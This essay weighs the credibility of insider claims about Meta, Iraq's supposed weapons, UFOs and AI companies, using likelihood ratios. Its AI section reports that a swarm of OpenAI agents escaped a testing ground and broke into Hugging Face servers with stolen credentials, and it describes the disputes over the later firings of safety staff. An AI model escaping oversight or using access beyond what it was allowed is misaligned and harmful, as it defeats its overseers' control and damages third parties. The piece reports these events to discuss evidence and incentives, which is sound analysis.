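Frances Haugen, a product manager, left Facebook in 2021 with tens of thousands of pages of internal documents. She gave them to the *Wall Street Journal*, the SEC and Congress. After she testified to the Senate that October, the company said that she had worked there for less than two years, had never attended a decision-making meeting with top executives and had not worked on some of the subjects she discussed.

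Those would be good reasons to doubt her opinion of what executives were thinking, but they don't affect a slide that Facebook's own researchers wrote. Walton's distinction between a speaker's word and evidence that others can examine explains why. The company did not call the papers forgeries, and it published two of the research presentations with its own notes. Outsiders then had to judge whether the papers were typical and whether journalists had read them correctly, rather than whether to trust Haugen.

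Genuine documents can mislead. Suppose a company's product is harmless, but 100 of its 100,000 internal documents sound damning. If a harmful product would have produced 500 such documents, a reader who saw only the worst 20 from an insider would see much the same thing in either case. She would learn far more from the total number of damning documents and the pages around each quotation. She could also ask a neutral person to draw documents at random.

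The size of Haugen's collection helped, because a group of news organisations later worked through redacted copies and could look for documents that contradicted her account. But she had chosen what to copy, and Facebook also chose the two presentations it published from everything it had.

### The research on Instagram

The most famous documents concerned teenagers on Instagram, which Facebook owns. The *Journal* quoted a slide saying that 32% of teenage girls felt Instagram made them feel worse when they already felt bad about their bodies. Another presentation covered teenagers who had had suicidal thoughts, and said that 6% of the Americans and 13% of the British traced them to Instagram. NPR later looked at how many people had actually answered:

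| Finding | People behind it | The wider picture |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram made 32% of girls feel worse about their bodies | About 150 girls who already had body-image problems | About 22% of these girls said it made them feel better, and 46% that it made no difference |
| 6% and 13% traced suicidal thoughts to Instagram | 16 teenagers who said so, in a survey of more than 2,500 | About 0.6% of everyone in the survey |

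Even if the 150 girls were typical of girls with body-image problems, the group is so small that the true figure could be anywhere from about 25% to 40%. The finding also covers only girls with such problems, so it doesn't mean that Instagram harms a third of all girls.

Facebook accused the *Journal* of selective quotation, with some justification. It said that for 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Yet Facebook's own staff wrote the most misleading line, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls", on a slide. Facebook later corrected it in its notes.

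The company also argued that the research was too small and informal to measure harm. If so, the same survey can't establish that Instagram helps with the other 11 problems. The survey recorded teenagers' own impressions of whether Instagram helped or hurt them, and people often don't know what is making them unhappy. Even a small share could be worrying, since 0.6% of ten million teenage users would be 60,000 people. The documents couldn't reliably show how much harm Instagram does, but they gave strong reason to run a better study, which the company was in the best position to do.

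### Later Facebook and Meta insiders

Sophie Zhang, a data scientist whom Facebook dismissed in 2020, made narrower claims that were easier to confirm. She said governments were using fake accounts and pages to deceive their own citizens, and that the company was slow to stop them. In 2019 Facebook announced that it had removed a network in Honduras, which it linked to people who managed social media for the government. In 2020 it removed thousands of pages that it linked to the youth wing of Azerbaijan's ruling party.

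Those announcements confirm what Zhang had seen, but they don't explain why Facebook took so long to act, nearly a year in the case of Honduras. Zhang thought the company cared mainly about countries that attracted bad publicity, and Facebook said it fundamentally disagreed. She had turned down about $64,000 in severance because accepting it would have restricted what she could say. Her refusal is good evidence that she was sincere, though she could still have been wrong about her managers' reasons.

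Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who returned as a consultant, had much larger samples than those in Haugen's papers. He told the Senate in 2023 about an internal survey of more than 200,000 Instagram users. Of those aged 13 to 15, 13% said they had received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram in the previous week. Meta replied that such surveys measure something different from its published figures, which count how often people view content that breaks its rules.

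Béjar's measure differs from Meta's much as Salehpour's percentage differs from Boeing's. In 2021 Meta said that bullying and harassment made up five or six of every 10,000 views on Instagram. Even at that low rate, a teenager who looked at 1,000 posts in a week would have about a 40% chance of seeing some. A count of views may also leave out private messages, where many sexual advances happen. Someone choosing a policy for children probably needs Béjar's measure more than Meta's, although it relies on users' own judgement of what was unwanted.

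In September 2025 Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, who had researched virtual reality at Meta, told a Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed evidence of harm to children. Sattizahn described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality. Sattizahn said a manager then ordered the researchers to delete the recording and notes. Meta called the allegations a few examples "stitched together" into a false story, and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in virtual reality since 2022.

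The number of approved studies doesn't show whether lawyers and managers removed anything from particular ones. If Sattizahn is right, some of the files that would support him no longer exist, so an outsider could conclude little from finding few reports of harm in Meta's records. His colleagues' accounts, deletion logs and messages from the day of the interview would be better evidence than the number of studies.

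### Evidence from the courts

Lawsuits have since forced Meta to hand over documents that no insider selected. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, DC ruled that Meta could not withhold certain legal advice about research on teenagers. According to the ruling, Meta's lawyers had told researchers to block or remove findings to limit the company's liability. Meta said these were ordinary legal discussions. The case makes Sattizahn's general account of lawyers interfering with research easier to believe, although it did not concern the interview in Germany.

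The next month, a filing by American school districts described Project Mercury, a study that Meta began in 2020. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project, and the school districts accused it of hiding proof of harm. The company said the method was flawed because people who expected to feel better without Facebook would report feeling better. This objection is reasonable, since participants in such a study always know whether they have stopped using Facebook.

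Published research supports Project Mercury's finding but suggests that the effect is small. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Hunt Allcott and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which a random group of adults were paid to leave Facebook for four weeks, which improved their well-being by about 0.09 standard deviations. The plaintiffs' lawyers also chose the passages in the filing, so selective quotation is still a problem, even though the other side can now produce the rest of the file.

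Two juries ruled against Meta in March 2026. In New Mexico, jurors found that it had misled the public about children's safety on its platforms and ordered it to pay $375 million. In Los Angeles, jurors found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a young woman who said she had become addicted as a child, and awarded her $6 million in total. Meta disputed both verdicts.

The New Mexico verdict supports the insiders' accusation that Meta's public assurances did not match what it knew. The Los Angeles jury found that the companies' negligence contributed substantially to one person's harm, which could be true whether Instagram is bad for a third of girls or for one in a hundred. Neither jury had to decide whether the 150 girls in the survey were typical, or what happened to the recording in Germany.

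## Insiders who were wrong, and the rules for grading sources

Unlike the insiders at Boeing and Facebook, who had measurements or documents that outsiders could argue about, Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi had little beyond a detailed story. He was an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany and told its intelligence service that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. German and American officials called him Curveball, and in 2003 his false story became part of the US case for invading Iraq.

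### An engineer the Americans could not question

Curveball said that Iraq had built seven mobile units to evade United Nations inspectors and that three had begun production, according to the Iraq Survey Group (2004), which searched for the weapons after the invasion. He gave six locations and named engineers who had worked on the project. He also claimed he was present in 1998 when an accident killed 12 workers.

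The 2005 *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, a panel President George W. Bush set up, explains how the Americans came to believe Curveball. He was an insider up to a point. He had worked for the government office he said ran the programme, and had apparently visited at least one of the places he described. But the office had fired him in 1995, the year he said the programme began.

His story also fitted what people already knew about Iraq, which had made about 30,000 litres of biological agents before the 1991 Gulf War and admitted it only in 1995. The commission did not blame anyone for suspecting that Iraq was hiding something again.

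Curveball wanted to stay in Germany, which gave him a reason to please his hosts. A CIA official noticed that he was more helpful before he secured resettlement than afterward. This is weak evidence of lying, since an honest refugee might also tire of interviews once he was safe. She also noticed that his information had improved markedly over time, which is more worrying, though a frightened witness may open up slowly.

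The Germans questioned Curveball and passed the results to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which circulated almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001. They told the Americans that he refused to speak to Americans and knew no English. One American did meet him, in May 2000, to check whether he had been exposed to a biological agent or vaccinated against one. The check was inconclusive. Curveball seemed to have a hangover, and he spoke excellent English, which meant that one of the reasons for keeping Americans away from him was untrue.

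The DIA branch that circulated Curveball's reports saw its job as passing them on, and left the analysts who read them to decide whether he was reliable. The analysts could judge whether the laboratories he described would work, but not whether he had ever seen one. OSHA and the Coast Guard left a similar gap between them in checking warnings about the Titan submersible.

### Support that was weaker than it looked

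In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies summarised their views in a National Intelligence Estimate. It expressed "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, and attributed the claim about mobile laboratories to several sources. These were the human sources behind it:

| Source | Reports on mobile laboratories | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| Curveball | About 100 | The CIA withdrew them as fabrications in 2004 |
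| Another asylum seeker | 1 | He contradicted it in October 2003 |
| A man introduced by the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group | 1 | The DIA declared him a fabricator in May 2002 |
| A source whose details are still classified | 1 | The commission called it problematic |

The DIA had declared the exile group's source a fabricator five months before the Estimate came out, but it had not withdrawn his report, and analysts started using it again that summer. An outsider who counts sources should therefore ask whether anyone has since disowned them. The commission also noticed that frequent articles on one subject in the president's daily briefing made claims seem confirmed, even when the articles all came from the same source.

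Physical and documentary evidence also supported Curveball's account. Satellite images and other intelligence confirmed that buildings were where he had said. American contractors found that his design worked, and UN inspectors had discovered Iraqi military papers that discussed "mobile fermentation". The head of the CIA group that dealt with the German service objected that the confirmed details showed only that he had been to the place. She was right about the buildings, since a former employee could describe them whether or not anyone made weapons there. The working design showed that he was a competent chemical engineer. The military papers were better evidence because they showed that Iraq had considered the idea, but they didn't show that it had built anything.

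Other images contradicted him. They showed a wall across the path that he said the trailers used. Analysts suggested that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites. That was possible, but they also needed to ask how likely it was. Suppose an analyst was 80% sure of Curveball's story. She thought there was a 5% chance of seeing a decoy wall there if the story was true, and a 50% chance of seeing an ordinary wall if it was false. The image should then have cut her confidence to 29%. (These figures are invented.)

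A CIA memo treated missing evidence the same way, saying that years of fruitless searches by UN inspectors "indicate they are well hidden". A failed search is evidence that something is well hidden only if you already know it exists.

### The doubts that did not reach Powell

In April 2002 another foreign intelligence service told the CIA that much of Curveball's reporting was probably true, but that he sometimes behaved like a fabricator. That autumn, a representative of the service handling him told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball was "crazy" and might be making things up, and that the service would deny this in public. The division chief passed the warning on but thought it was "no big deal" because he assumed the CIA had other good sources.

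In December the official who had questioned the supporting evidence argued about Curveball with a weapons analyst at a heated meeting. The assistant to the CIA's deputy director who had called the meeting regarded the analyst as the master of the case, and his written summary gave mostly her reasons for believing Curveball.

Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the mobile laboratories to the United Nations on 5 February 2003, after his staff spent days trying to remove doubtful material from the speech. The division chief says he warned the deputy director beforehand and mentioned the problem to CIA director George Tenet the night before the speech. The deputy director does not remember the warning, and Tenet says they never discussed it. The commission was confident that some doubts had reached the deputy director, but found no evidence that anyone told Powell. It noticed that the criticism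 became milder as people wrote it down and passed it up the hierarchy, much as the warning about Challenger's seals had.

The Estimate had also described Curveball as "credible". The agencies apparently meant only that his account was technically plausible, but most readers would have taken the word to mean he was trustworthy. Those readers needed to know that he was almost the only source and that no American had properly questioned him.

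### How the story collapsed

After the invasion, investigators interviewed the people Curveball had named. They all denied knowing about a mobile weapons programme, and the supposed designers had never heard of him. Travel records showed that he had been outside Iraq during the accident he claimed to have witnessed. Two captured trailers that had looked like his laboratories were almost certainly for making hydrogen. When the CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain why satellite images showed a wall blocking the route he had described for the trailers.

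The travel records refute his claim to have seen the accident, and the wall refutes his description of how the trailers moved. Neither shows that Iraq had no mobile laboratories. That is very likely, though, because the Iraq Survey Group searched and found none, and people who should have known denied there were any.

Some of this was available before the war. The Germans had confronted Janabi with a denial from his former boss, and he went back on his story, according to DefenceTalk's *Defector Admits Fabricating Crucial Iraq WMD Intel Report*. They continued to take him seriously anyway.

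The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments before the war. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* reported that the CIA later forced out analysts who argued that it should admit it had been duped.

In 2011 Janabi admitted to the *Guardian* that he had lied. He said he had wanted to bring down Saddam Hussein's government and was proud of the result, according to RFE/RL. Common Dreams (2011), which republished the *Guardian*'s report, says he watched in shock as the United States used his story to justify the war. The CIA had suspected that he lied to get asylum. His confession went against his interest, but his explanation didn't, since overthrowing a dictator is a nobler motive than getting asylum, though he may well have had both motives.

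### Details that anyone could know

American courts have also had to decide what it means to confirm part of a story. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller told police that a young man in a plaid shirt at a certain bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers found him there, searched him and found a gun. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the search was unlawful.

In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a tip must be "reliable in its assertion of illegality". The caller's description was accurate and helped the police find the right person, but anyone who walked past the bus stop could have given it, and it didn't show that the caller knew about a hidden gun. The caller also made no predictions that the police could have used to test that knowledge.

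In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the Court had accepted an anonymous tip that did make predictions. A letter to the police accused a married couple of selling drugs. It said the wife would drive their car to Florida, and the husband would fly down a few days later and drive it back full of drugs. Detectives confirmed that he flew to Florida and set off north in the car the next morning. The Court told judges to weigh all the circumstances together instead of applying a rigid test, and thought that someone who knew the couple's travel plans might well know about the drugs too. Justice Stevens, who dissented, thought it mattered that the letter was wrong about the wife, who drove back with her husband instead of flying home.

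A likelihood ratio can express the difference between the two tips. A caller can describe a plaid shirt correctly whether or not there is a gun, so the ratio for that detail is 1. Suppose someone who knew about a drug business would predict the trip correctly 60% of the time, and a malicious acquaintance who had made up the drug story would do so 10% of the time. The ratio is then 6, enough to raise a 10% suspicion to 40%. If the acquaintance were a close friend who knew all the couple's plans, the ratio would fall towards 1.

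The Court was more divided in *Navarette v. California* (2014). A woman had called the emergency line to report that a pickup truck had just run her off the road. Police followed the truck for about five minutes and saw nothing wrong with the driving. They stopped it anyway and found marijuana. Five justices thought the stop was lawful because the caller claimed to have seen the event herself, reported it promptly, and used a telephone system that could help police trace a false report. Justice Scalia replied for the other four that the truck's appearance and location were visible to everyone on the road.

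Scalia's point about the truck seems right, and the Court made the same point about the plaid shirt. But the majority had other reasons to trust the caller, which don't depend on confirming any details. Justice Kennedy had suggested something similar in his separate opinion in *Florida v. J.L.*, where he wrote that a truly anonymous informant puts nothing at risk, according to LexPlug's summary of the case.

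A legislator can use the same distinction when someone claims in an anonymous email that a product failed a safety test. If the writer correctly names the project, the building and the manager, he has probably worked there. To learn whether he knows about the test, she should ask for a detail that only someone close to it would know, such as the serial number of the failed part. A prediction would also help, for instance that engineers will quietly repeat the test on Thursday.

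She can act on less evidence than a court requires. The Court was deciding when police may search a person in the street, and it worried that a looser rule would let anyone harass an enemy with a phone call. Reading a company's test records is less intrusive than that kind of search. The U.S. Supreme Court's summary of the ruling notes that the justices also left open whether a more serious danger, such as a reported bomb, might justify a search on a weaker tip. That fits the earlier rule for ordering inspections.

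The police found something illegal in all three cases, but this doesn't show that anonymous tips are usually right. When police search someone and find nothing, there is no evidence to throw out and usually no criminal trial, so false tips rarely reach the Supreme Court.

### David Grusch's second-hand report

David Grusch, a former US Air Force intelligence officer, told a House subcommittee in July 2023 that the government had secretly recovered craft of non-human origin and was trying to copy them. He had worked on a Pentagon task force that studied UFOs, officially called unidentified anomalous phenomena (UAP). Grusch had not seen the craft himself. He said he had interviewed more than 40 witnesses over four years, and that some had shown him photographs and documents.

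Grusch testified under oath and probably believed what he said, but his honesty guarantees only that people told him these things. An invented example shows how quickly a claim can weaken as people pass it on. As before, a calm employee reports a danger with probability 0.30 if it is real and 0.03 if it isn't. Suppose everyone who hears such a report passes it on faithfully, but at each step a listener who has heard no such report has a 5% chance of coming away believing that he has.

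| Who tells the outsider | Likelihood ratio | A 10% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|
| The employee | 10 | 53% |
| Someone the employee told | 4.3 | 32% |
| Someone that person told | 3.0 | 25% |
| One more person along | 2.4 | 21% |

Everyone in this chain is honest. Very few people would give a hidden alien spacecraft a prior probability of 10%. An outsider who started at one in a million would rise only to about three in a million after a report with a likelihood ratio of 3. Forty independent reports of that quality would convince even her, but forty versions of one rumour would count for little more than a single report.

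The Pentagon's All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO) reviewed such claims in 2024 and attributed them largely to "circular reporting from a group of individuals who believe this to be the case" (quoted in Scientific American's *What Really Happened at the Pentagon’s Once-Hidden UFO Office?*). AARO thought most of these people were sincere. It found that the programmes they named either did not exist or were secret projects unrelated to aliens, according to a Pentagon spokesman in Universe Today's *Pentagon Report Rules Out UFO Cover-Up, But the Debate Goes On*.

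The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that AARO had found another possible origin. For decades, some officers joining secret Air Force programmes had received a fake briefing about a project to copy alien technology, as a sort of initiation prank. Many never learned it was a joke. An officer who had received one could honestly tell a colleague he had seen an official document about the craft.

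The findings differ in how firmly they dispose of each claim. The first two rows come from Smithsonian Magazine's *U.S. Has ‘No Evidence’ of Alien Technology, New Pentagon Report Finds*:

| Claim | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| A former officer touched an alien craft | The officer denied it on the record |
| People at a military base discussed aliens at a technology test | AARO concluded that the listener had misunderstood them |
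| A piece of metal came from an alien craft | AARO's tests found an ordinary manufactured alloy |
| The government has recovered non-human craft | Unsupported: nobody has produced public evidence, but no review could rule it out completely |

The first and third claims are refuted about as well as such claims can be, and the second is probably a mistake. But AARO's public report does not name the people interviewed, so an outsider can't tell how many of these stories Grusch had heard.

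Grusch rejected the review, saying AARO never got access to the programmes in question, according to UFOpedia's *AARO Historical Record Report, Volume I*. AARO said that nobody had obstructed it, but it would say the same if it had been deceived, so its assurance doesn't settle the matter. General Mark Milley, then the country's most senior military officer, told The Washington Times (2024) that he had seen no sign of such a programme, but that doesn't settle it either. If AARO had an even chance of finding a real programme, its failure to find one should halve the odds that there is one. Someone who started at 50% should then drop to about 33%, while someone who started at one in a million would have little reason to change their view.

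Some believers would not lower their estimate, because they expect a secret programme to be well hidden. CIA analysts made the same mistake about Iraq's laboratories. The Debrief published a better objection, that Congress had asked for a history of UAP but AARO had mainly written a history of earlier investigations. This is a fair criticism of the review, but it isn't evidence of recovered craft.

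Grusch did testify to one thing he knew first-hand, that officials had refused him access to certain programmes. That is easy to believe, and it would be true of any secret weapons project. Similarly, the *AARO FY2024 Annual Report* leaves some sightings unexplained, but those sightings don't confirm that there is a spacecraft in a hangar, and the office again found no evidence of alien technology.

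Officials sometimes call a complaint credible before they know whether it is true. In 2022 the intelligence agencies' inspector general reportedly found Grusch's complaint that officials were hiding information from Congress "credible and urgent". That is a legal standard for sending a complaint on to Congress. An outsider who took it to mean that the spacecraft claims were true would be misreading "credible" as people did in Curveball's case.

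### Grading the source and the information

Intelligence agencies have a system that should prevent this confusion. British naval intelligence developed the Admiralty code during the Second World War, and NATO still uses a version. It gives each report a letter for the source and a number for the information:

| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
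| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability unknown | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

F and 6 come last, but they mean that nobody knows, not that the report is worse than an E or a 5.

Curveball's reports show how the code works, though these grades are a reconstruction, not the ones officials gave. In early 2000 he had no record as a source, which rates an F. His story fitted Iraq's past behaviour but nobody independent had confirmed it, which rates a 3, so the report was F3. By October 2002 a grade of F4 would have been fairer, because the wall contradicted part of his story. Three other people had reported mobile laboratories, which might have tempted an analyst to raise the 3 to a 1, but one was a known fabricator and the other two had supplied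 a single report each. After the travel records arrived in January 2004, the grade would have been E5.

Powell would have learned more from "F4" than he did from "credible". But the code has no place to record that almost every report came from the same man, so a hundred reports marked F3 can look like a lot of evidence. It also works badly for hearsay. Grusch might get a B for events he saw himself, but the claim about spacecraft came from other people, each of whom needs a separate grade.

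People also use the code inconsistently. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) describe research from 1968 in which most reports got matching grades, such as A1, B2 or C3. Graders are supposed to judge the source and the information separately, but they seem to let one influence the other. A reader who discounts the report for both grades counts the same doubt twice.

Readers have trouble with the grades too. In 1975 a researcher named Samet gave US army captains reports with different codes and asked which of two camps was more likely to be attacked. Samet separately asked them what probability each code implied. In a third of cases, their two answers conflicted or did not clearly match.

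David Mandel, Daniel Irwin and colleagues asked intelligence analysts in 2023 to judge the same codes twice. The analysts seemed to contradict themselves most when the letter and number conflicted, as in A5. But the scoring method may have produced this result. Most people rate an A1 report close to 100% likely to be accurate, which leaves little room for their second answer to differ from the first.

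Kelly and colleagues, including Mandel, therefore tried again with a score that did not favour extreme answers. They tested 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 members of the public. Both groups were most consistent when the letter and number differed moderately, as in A3. When the researchers applied the new score to the 2023 data, the earlier pattern disappeared too. It is still unclear whether conflicting grades make people less consistent, but people certainly give different answers to the same code.

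A clearer result was that the wording of the question changed which report the analysts preferred. They thought an E1 report, which comes from an unreliable source but is confirmed by others, was more likely to be accurate than an A5 report. But they called the A5 report more trustworthy, even though the question was about the information and not the source. A legislator who asks her advisers whether they trust a report may therefore get a different answer than if she asks whether it is true.

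The participants saw only the codes, without any actual intelligence, so they had less information than real reports would give them. More than a third of the analysts were also unfamiliar with the scales. Neither Samet nor Kelly and colleagues tested the grade F, which most insiders would get because they are usually speaking out for the first time.

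## Warnings from inside AI companies

People who work at artificial intelligence (AI) companies often make two very different claims at once, for example that the company cut short a safety test and that its technology could one day cause a catastrophe. Company records can usually settle the first claim, but even someone who has read all of them may not be able to settle the second.

### Facts and forecasts

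In 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had rushed safety tests of a new model to meet a May release date, despite employees' concerns. That would have undermined a promise the company made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI replied, "We didn't cut corners on our safety process", though it admitted that the launch had been stressful, according to Press Herald (2024). An outsider with the test plan and results could see how long the tests took and what the company left out, and compare that with the wording of the promise. The two sides would then be working from the same facts, though they might still disagree about whether the tests were thorough enough.

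Fortune (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, believed the company was "fairly close" to artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) and wasn't ready for the consequences. An outsider checking this forecast with full access to OpenAI's files that summer could have learned how good its models were and what preparations it had made, but not what later models would do or how governments and rival companies would respond.

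An insider can prove one part of a warning and still leave the overall risk uncertain, as an invented example shows. Suppose a catastrophe would require the company to build a far more capable system (60% likely), its monitoring of that system to fail (30%), and no one else to step in (20%). If each probability is estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened, the overall chance is 3.6%. An insider then proves that the monitoring is poor, which raises the 30% to 90%. The chance of catastrophe triples to about 11%, but the other two figures are still guesses, and the insider may be no better at making them than anyone else. A legislator who rejects both guesses can still demand better monitoring.

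### Shares, careers and sales

AI companies often pay their staff partly in shares, so an employee who damages the company can also damage her own savings. In 2025, 12 former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. One of them, Todor Markov, told Fortune (2025) that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI shares and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. His willingness to risk that money is evidence that he was sincere, but not that he was right. Shares also give his former colleagues a reason to keep quiet.

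A former employee may have moved to a competitor, which could gain from the old employer's troubles. An insider who speaks out may never work at a large AI company again, but charities and research groups that worry about AI may be keen to hire her. An outsider should ask where the insider works now and when she arranged the move.

An AI company wants regulators to think its products are safe and investors to think they are powerful. A statement that a model is dangerously capable can therefore be good advertising, and outsiders shouldn't automatically treat it as a confession. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a testing ground. They had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The disclosure was embarrassing, but it also showed that the agents were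 skilled hackers. An admission that nobody had been watching them properly would be stronger evidence because it would not help the company's sales.

Companies also control most of the evidence. Nolan argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026) that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. In September 2026, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, complained that OpenAI had not released the Hugging Face incident logs he had asked for (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

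### Staff who were worried before they joined

People who think AI could be catastrophic are probably more likely than others to apply for jobs making it safer. Most of the former employees who joined Markov's brief had worked on safety or policy. Some worried staff leave for a company they expect to be more careful. According to ABC15, former OpenAI researchers with concerns about governance founded Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals.

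Outsiders may hear that 80% of a safety team fears a disaster. If 80% also feared one when they applied, the figure mainly reflects who applied. The confidence of the people who build and sell the products can reflect who applied too, since they might not have taken the job if they had thought the products were dangerous.

A warning is more informative when it reflects a change of mind. To use invented figures, suppose a researcher who was already convinced of the danger would issue a warning with probability 0.9 if what she saw inside was alarming and 0.7 if it was not. The likelihood ratio is about 1.3, so her warning should raise an outsider's estimate that it was alarming only from 10% to 12.5%. A researcher who joined as a sceptic might be as slow to raise a false alarm as the calm employee in the earlier example, whose report raised the legislator's estimate from 10% to 53%. The convinced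 researcher's reassurance would also be informative, because if she said a new model was fine, the outsider should lower the estimate from 10% to about 4%.

People sometimes change their minds for reasons unrelated to the evidence, such as wanting to fit in with new colleagues. Outsiders also hear more about insiders who become worried than about those who gradually stop worrying, because the second group is unlikely to resign in protest. In September 2026 a researcher left Anthropic with dire warnings about AI, partly because of the Hugging Face break-in, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). To judge how much that resignation should count, an outsider would want to know what the researcher believed a year earlier.

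People who worried about AI before joining a company can still be good judges of its risks. Someone who has spent years studying how AI systems escape monitoring may spot a fault that a sceptic would miss. But if she reached her view by reading published research, outsiders can read it too, and they shouldn't also count her view as inside knowledge. It helps to ask what she has seen at the company that she did not expect. Her prior beliefs matter much less if she reports something specific, such as a test that lasted two days instead of ten.

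Colleagues who read the same papers, attend the same meetings and discuss the same fears are not independent witnesses. Separate warnings sometimes also come from some of the same people. Less than two weeks after the court brief, former OpenAI employees signed an open letter opposing the company's plan to become a for-profit business. Fortune names nine of them, and five of those were among the 12 people who had joined the brief, so the brief and Fortune's list together include 16 critics.

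In July 2026, a much larger group of 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for the ability to slow the development of the most advanced AI. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi saw the level of support as evidence in itself. That many signatures show that the worry is not limited to a few cranks. But they aren't 1,224 separate observations, since everyone who signed had seen the same news about Hugging Face. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter, which probably made signing less risky. The most informative evidence would be signatures from people outside the safety teams and the number of staff who read the letter but declined to sign.

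### Exit agreements and the "right to warn"

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it dropped the terms. Whistleblowers later complained to the SEC that the company's severance and secrecy agreements were illegally restrictive. These claims were about as easy to check as an insider's claims can be, because the agreements were written down and a journalist could read them. The agreements also meant that outsiders could have learned little from former employees' silence.

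The next month, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It said AI companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported. The letter asked the companies to stop banning criticism, to let staff report concerns anonymously to boards and regulators, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed.

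Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the group offered few details. The signatories of the group's letter said confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. That may well be true, but people with nothing specific to report could have given the same explanation. An outsider could therefore accept the letter's case for better channels for raising concerns without becoming much more worried about any particular model.

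### The dismissals at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was METR's technical contact. His colleague Mikita Balesni worked on OpenAI's own investigation, and Jasmine Wang managed programmes for the safety team. On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed all three.

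A week later they published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leaders. In it, they urged the company to keep working with outside evaluators and preserve its ability to monitor its models, and said the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak. The three also denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to a news site, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

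Korbak, Balesni and Wang gave separate accounts of their dismissals. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Balesni said managers accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. Wang said the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said she had needed access to that inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it afterwards, but the department never did.

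OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, which suggests that this work was at least part of the complaint. In an internal memo, a research leader "strongly" agreed with the recommendations in their letter.

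Later reports added a possible reason for the firings. OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, a safety group that had worked with METR on the investigation. The chats used disappearing messages, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert. The three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

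Neither side disputes that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers or what jobs they did. OpenAI has not published the rule each person broke, the information involved or any message containing it. Disappearing messages make the dispute harder to resolve. People use them to hide leaks, but also to keep ordinary conversations private, and the deleted messages might have cleared the researchers.

OpenAI's vagueness is only weak evidence against it. Suppose a company inventing an excuse would avoid details 90% of the time, and one with a good reason would avoid them 70% of the time, because of legal advice or the need to protect the secret. An outsider who initially saw a 50% chance that OpenAI was inventing an excuse should then raise that estimate only to 56%.

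All three worked on safety, which also looks suspicious. If one in 20 employees did, three unrelated dismissals would all involve safety staff only about once in 8,000 times. But these dismissals were probably related, since the three were colleagues and the reports describe the same kind of chats. Safety staff also talk to outside researchers more than most employees, which gives them more chances to break a rule about information, whether or not anyone wants to silence them. Free Press Journal also says the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. A company that had just found a suspected spy might harshly punish any careless handling of secrets.

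OpenAI had also dismissed two safety researchers over alleged leaks in 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, had refused to sign a staff letter demanding that the board resign. thezvi relays Aschenbrenner's account in *OpenAI #8* but warns that it is only his side of the story. The dismissals are consistent with a company punishing its critics, but also with safety staff sharing too much with outsiders.

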